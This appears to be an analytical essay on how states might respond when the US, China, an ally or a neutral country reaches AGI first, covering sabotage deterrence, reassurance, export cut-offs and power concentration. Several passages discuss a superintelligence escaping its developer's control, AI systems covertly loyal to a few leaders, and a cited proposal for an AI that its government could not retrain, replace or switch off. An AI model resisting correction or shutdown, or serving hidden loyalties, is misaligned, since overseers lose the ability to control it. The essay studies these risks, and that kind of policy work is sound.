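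But the statistics cover only targets without nuclear weapons, and both the United States and China have them. Nuclear-armed states have rarely suffered such attacks. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but their government never launched any, and the Soviet Union didn't attack China in 1969. Iraq, already at war with an American-led coalition, did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991.

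Covert measures are more common. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Horschig) examines preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and finds that assassination was the most frequent method, followed by air strikes, sabotage and cyber weapons. The attacks also became more frequent over time. A scenario in which the trailing state either accepts defeat or bombs its rival therefore leaves out the measures in between, which governments have used most.

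### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could deter states from making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. A state that tried could expect its rivals to disable the project, covertly or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

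They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival controls the system and uses it to dominate others, or loses control of it and endangers everyone. They also think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises this as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop each other from racing to superintelligence.

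Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear those weapons and could do as it liked with its adversaries. MAIM is meant to prevent such a monopoly. In the Hangzhou case, China's AGI only matches human performance, so Washington would have grounds to act under MAIM only if it expected the system to lead quickly to superintelligence. Beijing would have to make the same judgement about an American AGI.

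Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats several objections that he and two RAND colleagues made earlier. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat of a strike isn't credible. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because superintelligence has no obvious threshold. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also prevent the strike, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

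A threat to attack on ambiguous evidence would also make false alarms more dangerous. Suppose each government reviews its intelligence once a month, and each review has a 3% chance of wrongly concluding that the rival is about to break away. If the errors are independent, each government would have a 67% chance of at least one false alarm over three years (1 − 0.97³⁶). Most false alarms would not lead to an attack, but the doctrine would give officials a reason to act on them.

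Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on each side being able to disable the other's project in a first strike.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these problems. They propose that governments agree in advance on which acts would bring which responses, make data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities. These measures would reduce misunderstandings and civilian deaths, but they would not help a government decide whether a transparent data centre was training an ordinary commercial model or a superintelligence.

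Data centres have already become military targets. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres used by the US military. Stopping a programme spread across China or the United States is very different from hitting a few buildings in the Gulf, because such a programme has far more sites and is protected by nuclear weapons.

### Preparing to come second

Governments can also prepare to survive a rival's lead without attacking the rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

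Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, puts more weight on cooperation. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather better intelligence about AI progress, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will on everyone.

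If the Chinese lead in the Hangzhou case turned out to be decisive, one of the four parts of Mazarr's strategy would already have failed. He considers such a lead highly unlikely and may be right, but planners study this case to find out what to do if it happens. Rideout relies on fewer assumptions about who is ahead, but hardening power grids and dispersing data centres takes years, so the work would have to be well under way before anyone knew that China had made the discovery.

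Rideout and MAIM also require different data centres. Under MAIM, each state must be able to see and damage the other's, while under Rideout a state protects its own and builds spares. Burdette and Demelash favour resilience and recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant sites to make an attack less attractive. But if only the leader hardened its sites, the state behind might conclude that the leader was preparing to race ahead without fear of interference, and that time for sabotage was running out.

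### The fear of being trampled

A leader can also try to persuade its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest study how the United States might do this if it acquired powerful AI far ahead of everyone else. They use "trampling" for the worst outcome its adversaries might imagine, in which the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. The United States might not intend this, or even be capable of it, but a government that believed otherwise could still attack.

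The difficulty is that a promise made before AGI has to hold after it. Suppose Washington deposited a trillion dollars with a neutral country, to be forfeited if it used AI to threaten China's survival. That would be an enormous sum today, but if AGI then multiplied the American economy by ten, losing the deposit might seem minor compared with dominating the world. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Even an aggressive government might therefore pay the deposit, wait until it was strong enough, and break the promise.

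Governments' intentions can change too, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A president who sincerely promised restraint in 2027 might be replaced in January 2029 by a successor with other plans, or might change plans once domination became possible. Public promises put a leader's reputation at stake, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

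They are more hopeful about measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible, though the strongest ones they discuss depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They also point out that Washington might not need to reassure Beijing completely, because Chinese leaders could doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to trample China.

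Suppose Beijing puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 40%, each assuming the one before. The chance of being trampled is then 12% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4). That is far below the 80% at which open war looked worthwhile in the earlier calculation, but slightly above the 10% for sabotage. If American promises and safeguards halved the last figure to 20%, the total would fall to 6% and sabotage would no longer look worthwhile, so even a promise that Beijing only half believed could make a difference.

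Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and that they do not, for now, expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If so, Washington has time to reassure them, but American officials could easily make them fear such a moment by talking as if a decisive advantage were close.

In the Hangzhou case, Beijing would have to reassure Washington, and the power shift problem would be the same. The type shift problem would differ because American planners would worry less about an election replacing the leader who made the promise, and more about that leader changing his mind with no independent court or legislature to stop him. Chinese planners could reply that American courts and Congress have not always stopped presidents from using force abroad.

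The United States and China would find it easier to agree on limits before either knew which of them would need reassurance. The current American lead makes agreement harder, because both governments expect the United States to make the promises and China to rely on them. If a lab in Hangzhou had a credible chance of reaching advanced AI first, American officials would have a selfish reason to want rules that also bind the leader.

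## What changes when an ally or one's own side is first?

Rules that bind the leader would also protect its allies, though an ally's fears differ from a rival's. In the San Francisco case, where an American laboratory has AGI seven months before anyone else, Germany expects to buy the system, so it has to worry about the price, the conditions and the chance that a later president ends the sale, rather than about an American attack. Washington has to decide how far to use its lead, what to share with partners, how to calm frightened rivals and who inside the United States gives the AI orders.

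Scenario writers often merge the case where an ally is first with the case where one's own side is first. RAND's The New '90s is a single story of American success, in which the leader is an ally to a German reader and their own country to an American reader.

### Dependence on an American leader

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) describes a possible world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers". The makers could influence how fast other economies grow by deciding who gets their systems and on what terms. Europe looks like a taker. It hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and its start-ups attract about 6% of AI venture capital. In 2024 it produced three notable models, excluding Google DeepMind's, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China.

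America's allies have already lost access to advanced American AI models once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, describes a US Commerce Department directive from June 2026 that required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost them without warning and had no contractual remedy. According to a law firm's briefing cited in the paper, the department authorised release to specific trusted partners, but being a US ally was not enough to keep the models available.

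The Biden administration had already treated allies unequally. Its rules on the spread of AI, since revoked, limited how many advanced chips 18 EU member states could buy, and most of those states belong to NATO.

A planner can estimate how likely a cut-off must be to justify a less convenient system. Suppose a country gains 10 units of benefit in a normal year by running its hospitals and banks on the best American model, but loses 10 in a year when Washington cuts off access. If it ran those services on open-weight models in its own data centres, it would gain 8 in a normal year and 4 in a year with a cut-off. The open-weight system is better once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 12.5% (10 − 20p = 8 − 4p, so p = 2/16). One withdrawal isn't enough to estimate the yearly chance, but it makes 12.5% hard to dismiss.

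Negele and colleagues suggest sorting uses in a similar way. Armed forces, intelligence services and critical infrastructure probably need systems under full European control, while less sensitive users could rely on a foreign supplier that gives credible assurances. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can control where and how their models run, but only a few could train new ones as fast as the leaders. Relying on open-weight models would leave Europe partly dependent on China instead, because Chinese companies now lead in publishing them.

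### What Europe could ask for, and with what leverage

A European negotiator might ask for the same commercial terms as American customers, comparable access for European armed forces, a guaranteed share of computing capacity and several months' notice before any cut-off. Giving Washington a reason to agree is harder than making these requests.

| Lever | What Europe could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
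| Chipmaking machines | Delay deliveries or refuse maintenance | The machines rely on American technology, which brings them under American export rules |
| The Single Market | Admit AI companies only if they guarantee access to their best models | Washington can overrule a company's guarantee |
| Data centres | Host American companies' computers in return for access | Electricity costs more than in the United States |
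| A Chinese alternative | Buy Chinese models, or sell China more equipment | Europe relies on American military protection |

The machines come from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the equipment that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chatham House, the London think tank, cites it as an example of how a middle power can gain influence by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. But Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could easily use this influence against the United States, because ASML depends on its American laser division, export controls remain mainly a national matter within the EU, and Europe needs American security guarantees, cloud services and energy. Withholding new machines would also reduce the supply of chips only in later years, without affecting those already in American data centres. Only a refusal to maintain existing machines might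 work quickly enough against a seven-month lead, and that would damage chip factories in Taiwan first.

The EU has used access to its Single Market of about 440 million consumers as a bargaining tool before. Switzerland got partial access only by accepting the free movement of people. American AI companies will want European customers, since some projections put the cost of a single training run in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. This gives Europe some influence over companies, but the June directive came from a government, and a contract with Anthropic would not have helped a European bank if Anthropic had no licence to serve it.

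How much the leader loses by shutting allies out depends on what makes its AI valuable. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts a world in which AI mainly strengthens armed forces with one in which it mainly speeds up research and production. The leader loses little by keeping its systems to itself in the military scenario, but in the economic one it benefits from its lead only by spreading the technology through its own economy and, ideally, its allies' economies. Europe therefore has less bargaining power in the military scenario, where exclusion would also be more dangerous.

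Access might also come with conditions about third countries. Anton Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes exclusive deals in which a great power offers AI in return for resources or manufacturing capacity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends portability, the ability to move one's work to another supplier, which an exclusive deal would take away.

A 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought proposes a tougher approach, in which middle powers should be willing to turn to China if Washington refuses them access, and should make this threat credible before they need it. Later they could demand the means to destroy American data centres in case the United States breaks its promises, which would apply deterrence by sabotage between allies. The essay also proposes that the United States build a superintelligence that refuses to help it attack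 or dominate other countries. For that to be binding, Americans would have to be unable to retrain, replace or switch off the system, which the essay admits might seem insane to them.

These demands are far outside current politics, and a government that relies on American nuclear weapons would struggle to make a believable threat to join China. The essay's point about timing is more useful. Allies lose leverage as the leader pulls ahead, so Europe would get better terms by asking before an American company reached AGI.

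Allies could instead build frontier models together. Leicht argues for importing American systems in *Import Imperatives*, but he favours a joint project by allied democracies in an interview posted by Tom Reed, and estimates it would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than 1% of the EU's annual output even if the EU paid for all of it. Much less money has been committed so far. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, of which only €7 billion is new public money.

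An allied project could help allies bargain with Washington even if it never caught up with the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that allies would rather join an American-led project, contributing money and resources in return for consultation and a share of the benefits. If Washington shut them out, they could threaten to proceed without it. Forethought thinks it would be very hard for them to catch up, which weakens the threat, but Washington might still prefer to have their money and engineers on its own project.

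### An allied leader seen from Washington

Suppose the cheap training method is discovered in Paris instead, and France has AGI seven months before the United States. The history of nuclear weapons gives French planners reasons to doubt that Washington would welcome an ally's success and wait for its share.

In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park to continue their countries' partnership on the atomic bomb after the war. According to the UK Defence Journal, hardly anyone in the American government except Roosevelt knew of the agreement. After he died, officials could not find the American copy, and some doubted that the photocopy the British sent was genuine. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to share nuclear information with Britain. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*,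 Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and on 3 July 1958, almost twelve years after the Act, the two countries signed an agreement to cooperate again.

British officials said that many American scientists, intelligence officials and politicians thought the Act was a mistake and worked with them to get it repealed, according to Baylis, a historian of the relationship. But cooperation resumed only after Britain had its own weapons, and it weakened when Britain had less to offer. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) cites a British memo recording that the United States withdrew all but basic technical support between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had stopped testing. In the 1980s, British officials still feared a complete cut-off.

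The United States went further with other allies and tried to stop them from getting the bomb at all. Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States has worked since 1945 to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among "friend and foe alike". Its tools included treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. In Gavin's account, the United States wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action, and an ally's bomb could threaten both. A French bomb, for example, might draw it into a war that France had started.

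Alliances gave Washington more ways to apply pressure. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* studies West Germany's interest in the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that promising to protect an ally may not be enough to restrain it, and that the protector may also have to threaten to withdraw that protection. The Wilson Center's *Defending Frenemies* presents Jeffrey Taliaferro's history of how successive presidents used inducements and threats against the nuclear programmes of Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Of the four, only Israel and Pakistan built weapons despite these efforts.

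The Paris case differs from all of these because the ally is ahead. In nuclear history the United States was always first, so that history doesn't show how Washington would treat an ally with a revolutionary technology that the United States lacked. It might be more generous because it would want something from the ally, but it could also apply strong pressure. American export controls already cover foreign goods made with American technology, including most advanced chips. A threat to cut off chips would matter less to a laboratory whose method needs few of them, but Washington could still block its access to cloud services, buy the company, hire its researchers or cast doubt on NATO's guarantee. If the breakthrough came at Google DeepMind in London, the laboratory's American parent company would already own it.

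A plan that relies on an ally's lead should therefore treat sharing as an assumption that could fail. Brazil's planners wrote scenarios with and without open weights. European planners could similarly write one scenario in which the United States leads and shares its best models, and another in which it leads and keeps them to itself. The British case supports both versions, since the United States ended cooperation within about a year of a joint victory, but the 1958 agreement is still in force.

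### Three barriers to winning

When one's own side is first, the easiest danger to overlook is domestic. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to refute the case for an American race to superintelligence. Supporters of such a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument, then describes three barriers that a state would have to overcome to win.

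One danger is war with a rival that attacks before the system is ready. Better security would not remove this danger. If China can steal the American work, it keeps up and the lead disappears, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. China might not attack if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to make its system safe.

The next barrier is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is, but they argue that if AI would give its developer a decisive advantage, loss of control would be both more harmful and more probable. A system strong enough to defeat every army would threaten its own developer if it escaped control. To get that far ahead of other countries' forces and AI systems, it would also have to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to replace safety methods that no longer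 worked.

A state that avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence would still face the danger of concentrated power. A system that let the United States overpower every other country would also let whoever directed it overpower everyone else in the United States. Whoever directed it might be a company, the head of a government project or part of the security services, and would then obey Congress and the courts only by choice. A race makes this danger worse because developers work quickly and in secret, without public debate. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful American project could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

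An American voter may prefer an American lead because elections and courts limit what the government can do with it. If the lead removes those limits, the voter has less reason to prefer it to another country's. An American lead would still differ from a Chinese one, because the United States would start with independent institutions that might resist, but planners could not assume that those institutions would survive.

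The argument is weaker if superintelligence brings no decisive advantage. But seizing power in one country may require a much smaller advantage than disarming a nuclear rival, because the people involved would already be inside the government or have access to its systems. AI could therefore endanger a democracy from within even if that country never gained a decisive lead over its rivals.

### Would both sides rather hold back?

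Katzke and Futerman think these dangers give both superpowers a reason not to race. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They call this a trust dilemma, because each state wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing no matter what the other did.

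With these numbers, holding back requires very little trust. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back yields 10q on average and racing yields 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better once q exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. But this result depends on winning alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour a race and people who oppose it may therefore disagree mostly about how much winning alone is worth.

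Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could persuade itself to race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. A treaty that both sides could verify would change the decision by reducing the chance that China builds one, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize inspection.

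### The case for a coalition of democracies

Aschenbrenner argues the opposite in *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a treaty between equals would collapse because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly restarting its programme. He would rather see an American-led coalition of democracies build a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical stage. Once the coalition was clearly going to win, it would offer China and others the peaceful benefits of AI and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI.

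Being able to pause addresses the worry about loss of control fairly well, provided the lead is long enough. A coalition 24 months ahead could pause for six and still be 18 months ahead. With the present American lead of about seven months, the same pause would leave a lead of about one month.

The answer on war is less convincing. China would receive the offer just as it realised it was about to lose, when it had the strongest reason to attack. Aschenbrenner hopes the offer would prevent a last attempt at sabotage, but he also expects a tremendous temptation to strike first, at least initially. The promise of non-interference also has the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

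Aschenbrenner favors democracy because it lets people correct their mistakes. He does not claim to know the right values, and he fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his own values permanent. Robotic soldiers and police would obey one leader completely, which would end the risk of coups and revolts. But an elected president with the same forces would have the same opportunity. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to stop a president from taking it, whereas Katzke and Futerman doubt that it could restrain anyone with so much power. Using part of the lead to build legal and technical safeguards might help, but Aschenbrenner's plan reserves that time for making the AI safe rather than for limiting the people who command it.

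### Who gives the orders at home?

Researchers have only recently begun to study how AI could help a small group seize power, and Negele and colleagues note that the work is still mostly theoretical. People who attempt a coup today need many others to cooperate, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems loyal to a few leaders would remove much of the need for that cooperation, and outsiders might not be able to detect the loyalty. Company executives and senior officials are the people most likely to control such systems.

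Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. If AI replaced most human work, income would shift from workers to the owners of models and computers. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' labour would have less reason to listen to them.

Making AI obey its developer does not solve either problem, because a usurper would want an obedient system. Katzke and Futerman compare a better design to a soldier who refuses illegal orders. The system would follow constitutional principles even when the people running it instructed otherwise. Someone would have to choose those principles and check that nobody had secretly changed them. Negele and colleagues find that technical and legal safeguards against such coups remain theoretical.

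The US government and AI companies already disagree over who decides how AI systems are used. Forethought recalls that the government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted that its systems not be used for legal mass surveillance. Neither outcome would by itself have put control in safe hands, because a company cannot stop an abusive president if the government always prevails, and executives decide what an elected government may do if the company prevails.

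Allies could provide an outside check. Forethought argues that middle powers have an interest in keeping the United States democratic, because they expect a democracy to be a more reliable partner. It also argues that the survival of middle powers as strong democracies would matter if the American system failed. A larger number of independent powers could mean more wars and more racing. But an American who worries about who will control the first superintelligence has a reason to want Europe to keep some leverage, even when that leverage makes the American lead harder to use.

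## What changes when a neutral state is first?

Suppose researchers in Zurich discover the cheap training method, so that Switzerland has AGI seven months before anyone else. As a neutral state, Switzerland would have no alliance obligations to either great power, so neither could appeal to a shared treaty as an ally could. Neither would have promised to protect Switzerland, either.

Nobody appears to have published a set of scenarios in which a neutral state leads. Planners have to infer what would happen in the Zurich case from events that only partly resemble it, so their conclusions are less secure than those about an American or Chinese lead.

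### Neutral by law or by policy

Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a state that is neutral in a war may not help either side, and neither side may move troops across its territory. Switzerland has also committed itself to permanent neutrality, so it stays out of military alliances in peacetime. The conventions bar a neutral government from supplying war material, but it does not have to stop private companies from exporting it. Any restrictions it does place on those exports must apply equally to both sides. In a war over Taiwan, a Swiss company could arguably sell its AGI to both Washington and Beijing, but a Swiss government laboratory could not sell either of them a system for planning attacks.

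Non-alignment is a policy of staying out of great-power blocs, and it creates no legal duties. India, which helped found the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961, signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. A state that hedges takes benefits from rival powers while avoiding commitments it cannot reverse. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) long did this by hosting American troops and buying Chinese technology. In AI, however, it has had to choose between the two countries. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for advanced Nvidia chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

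### Who could do it?

A neutral leader would need chips, electricity, researchers and some way around American export controls. It could negotiate a licence, buy Chinese chips or find a method that needs few chips.

| | UAE | India | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Hedges, but sides with the US on AI | Non-aligned | Permanently neutral |
| Chips | Nvidia's, with American permission | About 38,000 in a government-subsidised pool at the end of 2025, mostly American designs | About 10,000 from Nvidia in Alps, the national research supercomputer |
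| Electricity | Plans a 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 0.2 gigawatts due in 2026 | Large grid, but many other users | A 5-gigawatt campus would use about three quarters as much as the whole country does now |
| Researchers | Recruits many from abroad | Trains very many, but loses some of the best to American companies | Two leading technical universities, where American companies also recruit |

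The American company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips at a single site in 2024, so neither India's pool of chips nor Switzerland's Alps supercomputer could match the leading developers in scale. The UAE might come closer, but the first part of its campus, Stargate UAE, is a project with OpenAI and other American companies. The project will give Emirati ministries and businesses access to the best models without making the UAE their developer.

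American policy can also change after construction has started. In November, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, which MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes as a new risk to a $153 billion regional pipeline. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, adds that the Gulf relies so heavily on Nvidia that trouble inside the company endangers its plans. But Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, thinks the uncertainty could give the region's own technology companies an advantage.

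India would be the hardest of the three to coerce, since it has nuclear weapons and an enormous market. Switzerland has neither, but its universities make a surprise discovery there plausible. A neutral state is more likely to lead through a better method than through bigger data centres. Rivals can copy a method, so the lead would probably be short.

### A prize worth more to others than to its owner

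Suppose one chip can run ten copies of the Swiss system. The 10,000 chips in the Alps supercomputer could run 100,000 copies, while an American company with a million chips could run ten million. The company could do a hundred times as much work with the same weights, so Washington has a strong motive to obtain them, and so does Beijing.

If either government fears that the other will get the system first, it has a reason to act against Switzerland, even if it doesn't fear Switzerland itself. Britain reasoned this way in 1807, when Denmark was neutral and had a large fleet that Napoleon might seize. The British demanded the ships, bombarded Copenhagen when the Danes refused, and took the fleet. Denmark then joined Napoleon's side.

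A great power would probably try to buy the system before using violence, but the price would depend on how easily it could steal the weights. Suppose exclusive use is worth 100 to Washington, and an attempted theft would cost 10 and have a 60% chance of success. Stealing is then worth 50 on average (0.6 × 100 − 10), so Washington would pay no more than 50 for a licence. If better security cut the chance of success to 20%, stealing would be worth only 10, and Washington would pay up to 90. A small state that could never win a war might therefore gain more from spending on computer security than on tanks.

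Good security does not protect against economic pressure. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS paid the United States $780 million and handed over the names of American clients, despite Switzerland's tradition of bank secrecy, because prosecution in its most important foreign market would have been too damaging. An AI company in Zurich that needed American chips, customers and cloud services would be vulnerable to similar pressure.

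### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles.

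Amazon divides each region into at least three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and disrupted several large banks. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance of losing at least two would be about 0.03%. That figure is reassuring about fires and power cuts but not about attacks, because an attacker can choose to target two zones.

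The damage was also slow to repair. In September, Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, and it had given up on recovering data that customers in Bahrain had not moved in time. Bahrain had lost a second zone in April. In July, Iran claimed, with only its own account as support, that it had destroyed Amazon's main hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

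Iran did not regard its targets as neutral. Both countries host American forces, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because Amazon runs American military work there. The strikes are therefore better evidence of what happens to a state that serves one side than of how a great power would treat a real neutral. But if a Swiss company sold its AGI to the Pentagon, Switzerland might soon be in Bahrain's position. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments in the region to give "No finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that help Iran's attackers, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

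Unlike Iran, which lost nothing by destroying Amazon's computers, the United States or China would want the Swiss model's weights intact. Each would therefore have reason to prefer hacking, bribery or recruiting the researchers, and to consider bombing only if its rival were about to get the system.

Emirati officials are considering spreading their campus across the country, with some of it underground or inside mountains and with built-in air defences, The Straits Times reports. The site's location was not publicly known, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of it. Switzerland could also build inside mountains, and companies already run data centres in its old army bunkers, but it would still depend on its neighbours for cables and for every imported chip.

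### What could the leader do with its system?

Selling to everyone seems the natural choice for a neutral state, because if the United States and China can both buy the system on the same terms, neither has to seize it to keep up with the other. But Switzerland would have to rent computers abroad to serve so many customers, and the host country could interrupt the sales. The Swiss could avoid this by publishing the weights, as their universities did in 2025 with a much weaker model, Apertus. Publishing would remove the motive for theft, but the Swiss would lose most of the income and any control over who uses the system.

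Customers would also have to believe that the seller was neutral. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it because it was Swiss. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and read its customers' messages. Any government offered a Swiss AGI would remember this, and might insist on running the model on its own computers.

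Joining a bloc would bring Switzerland chips and military protection, and would turn the Zurich case into one in which an ally is first. Switzerland could ask for the most just before it chose, while both sides were still making offers. That would also be the most dangerous moment, because the side that expected to be rejected would have a strong reason to steal or sabotage the system before Switzerland signed. A quick, secret agreement would be safer than an open competition, but would probably win Switzerland fewer concessions.

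The Swiss could give the system to an international body in which both great powers had a vote, so neither would need to fear the other controlling it alone. The difficulty is setting up such a body in time. Scientists proposed CERN, the European physics laboratory outside Geneva, in 1949, and its founding convention took effect in 1954. A new organisation would have to open within the seven-month lead. An existing one could start sooner but would lack the computers and staff.

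Keeping the discovery secret would give any of these plans more time, and a training method in Zurich would be easier to hide than a campus in Abu Dhabi. But a secret system would earn no money, and if foreign intelligence agencies discovered it, they would take the secrecy as a sign that the state was preparing for something worse than a sale.

### Sweden and the bomb

Sweden, neutral throughout the Cold War, spent more than twenty years deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Its defence research institute began studying the bomb in 1945. Swedish officers feared a Soviet landing on the Baltic coast, and no ally was obliged to help them resist it. In the 1950s the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, openly called for nuclear weapons. Planners had in mind about 100 small weapons to use against an invasion.

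Sweden had its own uranium and developed heavy-water reactors that could produce plutonium as well as energy. When the governing Social Democrats split over whether to build a bomb in the late 1950s, the government postponed the decision and allowed research into protection against nuclear weapons. Scientists did some work on weapon design under the label of protection research.

The United States opposed a Swedish bomb but relied on incentives rather than threats. It offered Sweden reactor technology and cheap enriched uranium for peaceful use only, which made Sweden's expensive domestic nuclear program harder to justify. By 1960, American policy also envisaged helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, even though the two countries had no alliance.

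The bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and the party's women's federation campaigned against it. Many officers came to believe that nuclear weapons would make Sweden a target and that American ones protected it anyway. Sweden gave up the option by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

In the UAE's bargain over Nvidia chips, Washington similarly supplied a technology cheaply or on good terms and asked for restraint in return. The parallel is weaker for the Zurich case. The United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a Swedish bomb would not have changed the balance between them, and Washington could wait two decades for the Swedes to decide. It would be much less patient with a neutral state that had something neither superpower had.

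### Building a neutral leader on purpose

Several proposals would have many countries share the first AGI, so that the leader would be nobody's adversary. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests sharing it through the stock market. One or more companies would develop AGI under a government's safety rules, and people, funds and governments worldwide, including the host's rivals, could buy shares. In his example, a single country might hold up to 20%. Rivals would have less reason to race or sabotage because they would share in the profits and have some votes. Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and says he is not strongly convinced of it.

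He argues that it would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, he estimates about 0.96 for such a project and 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. The difference is modest, and in practice control would depend on who held the voting shares.

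Bostrom prefers this to an AGI project modelled on CERN, which would need huge public funding and would struggle to stop spying among staff from many countries. Another model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium whose member states had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. It was based in Washington, and the Soviet Union set up a competing system. Bostrom expects that rival powers would probably keep their own AGI projects too.

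The main objection is that a company with shareholders around the world still has its headquarters in one country. Bostrom accepts that the host government could block a product or restrict its sale abroad, and he suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and a technical lock to make seizure harder. For example, nine countries could each hold a key that sends regular signals to the data centres, which would run only while at least four signals arrived. Any six countries could then shut the project down by withholding their signals, but five could not. The lock's weak point is that the host physically possesses the computers on its soil, so its engineers might remove the lock or copy the weights to machines without one.

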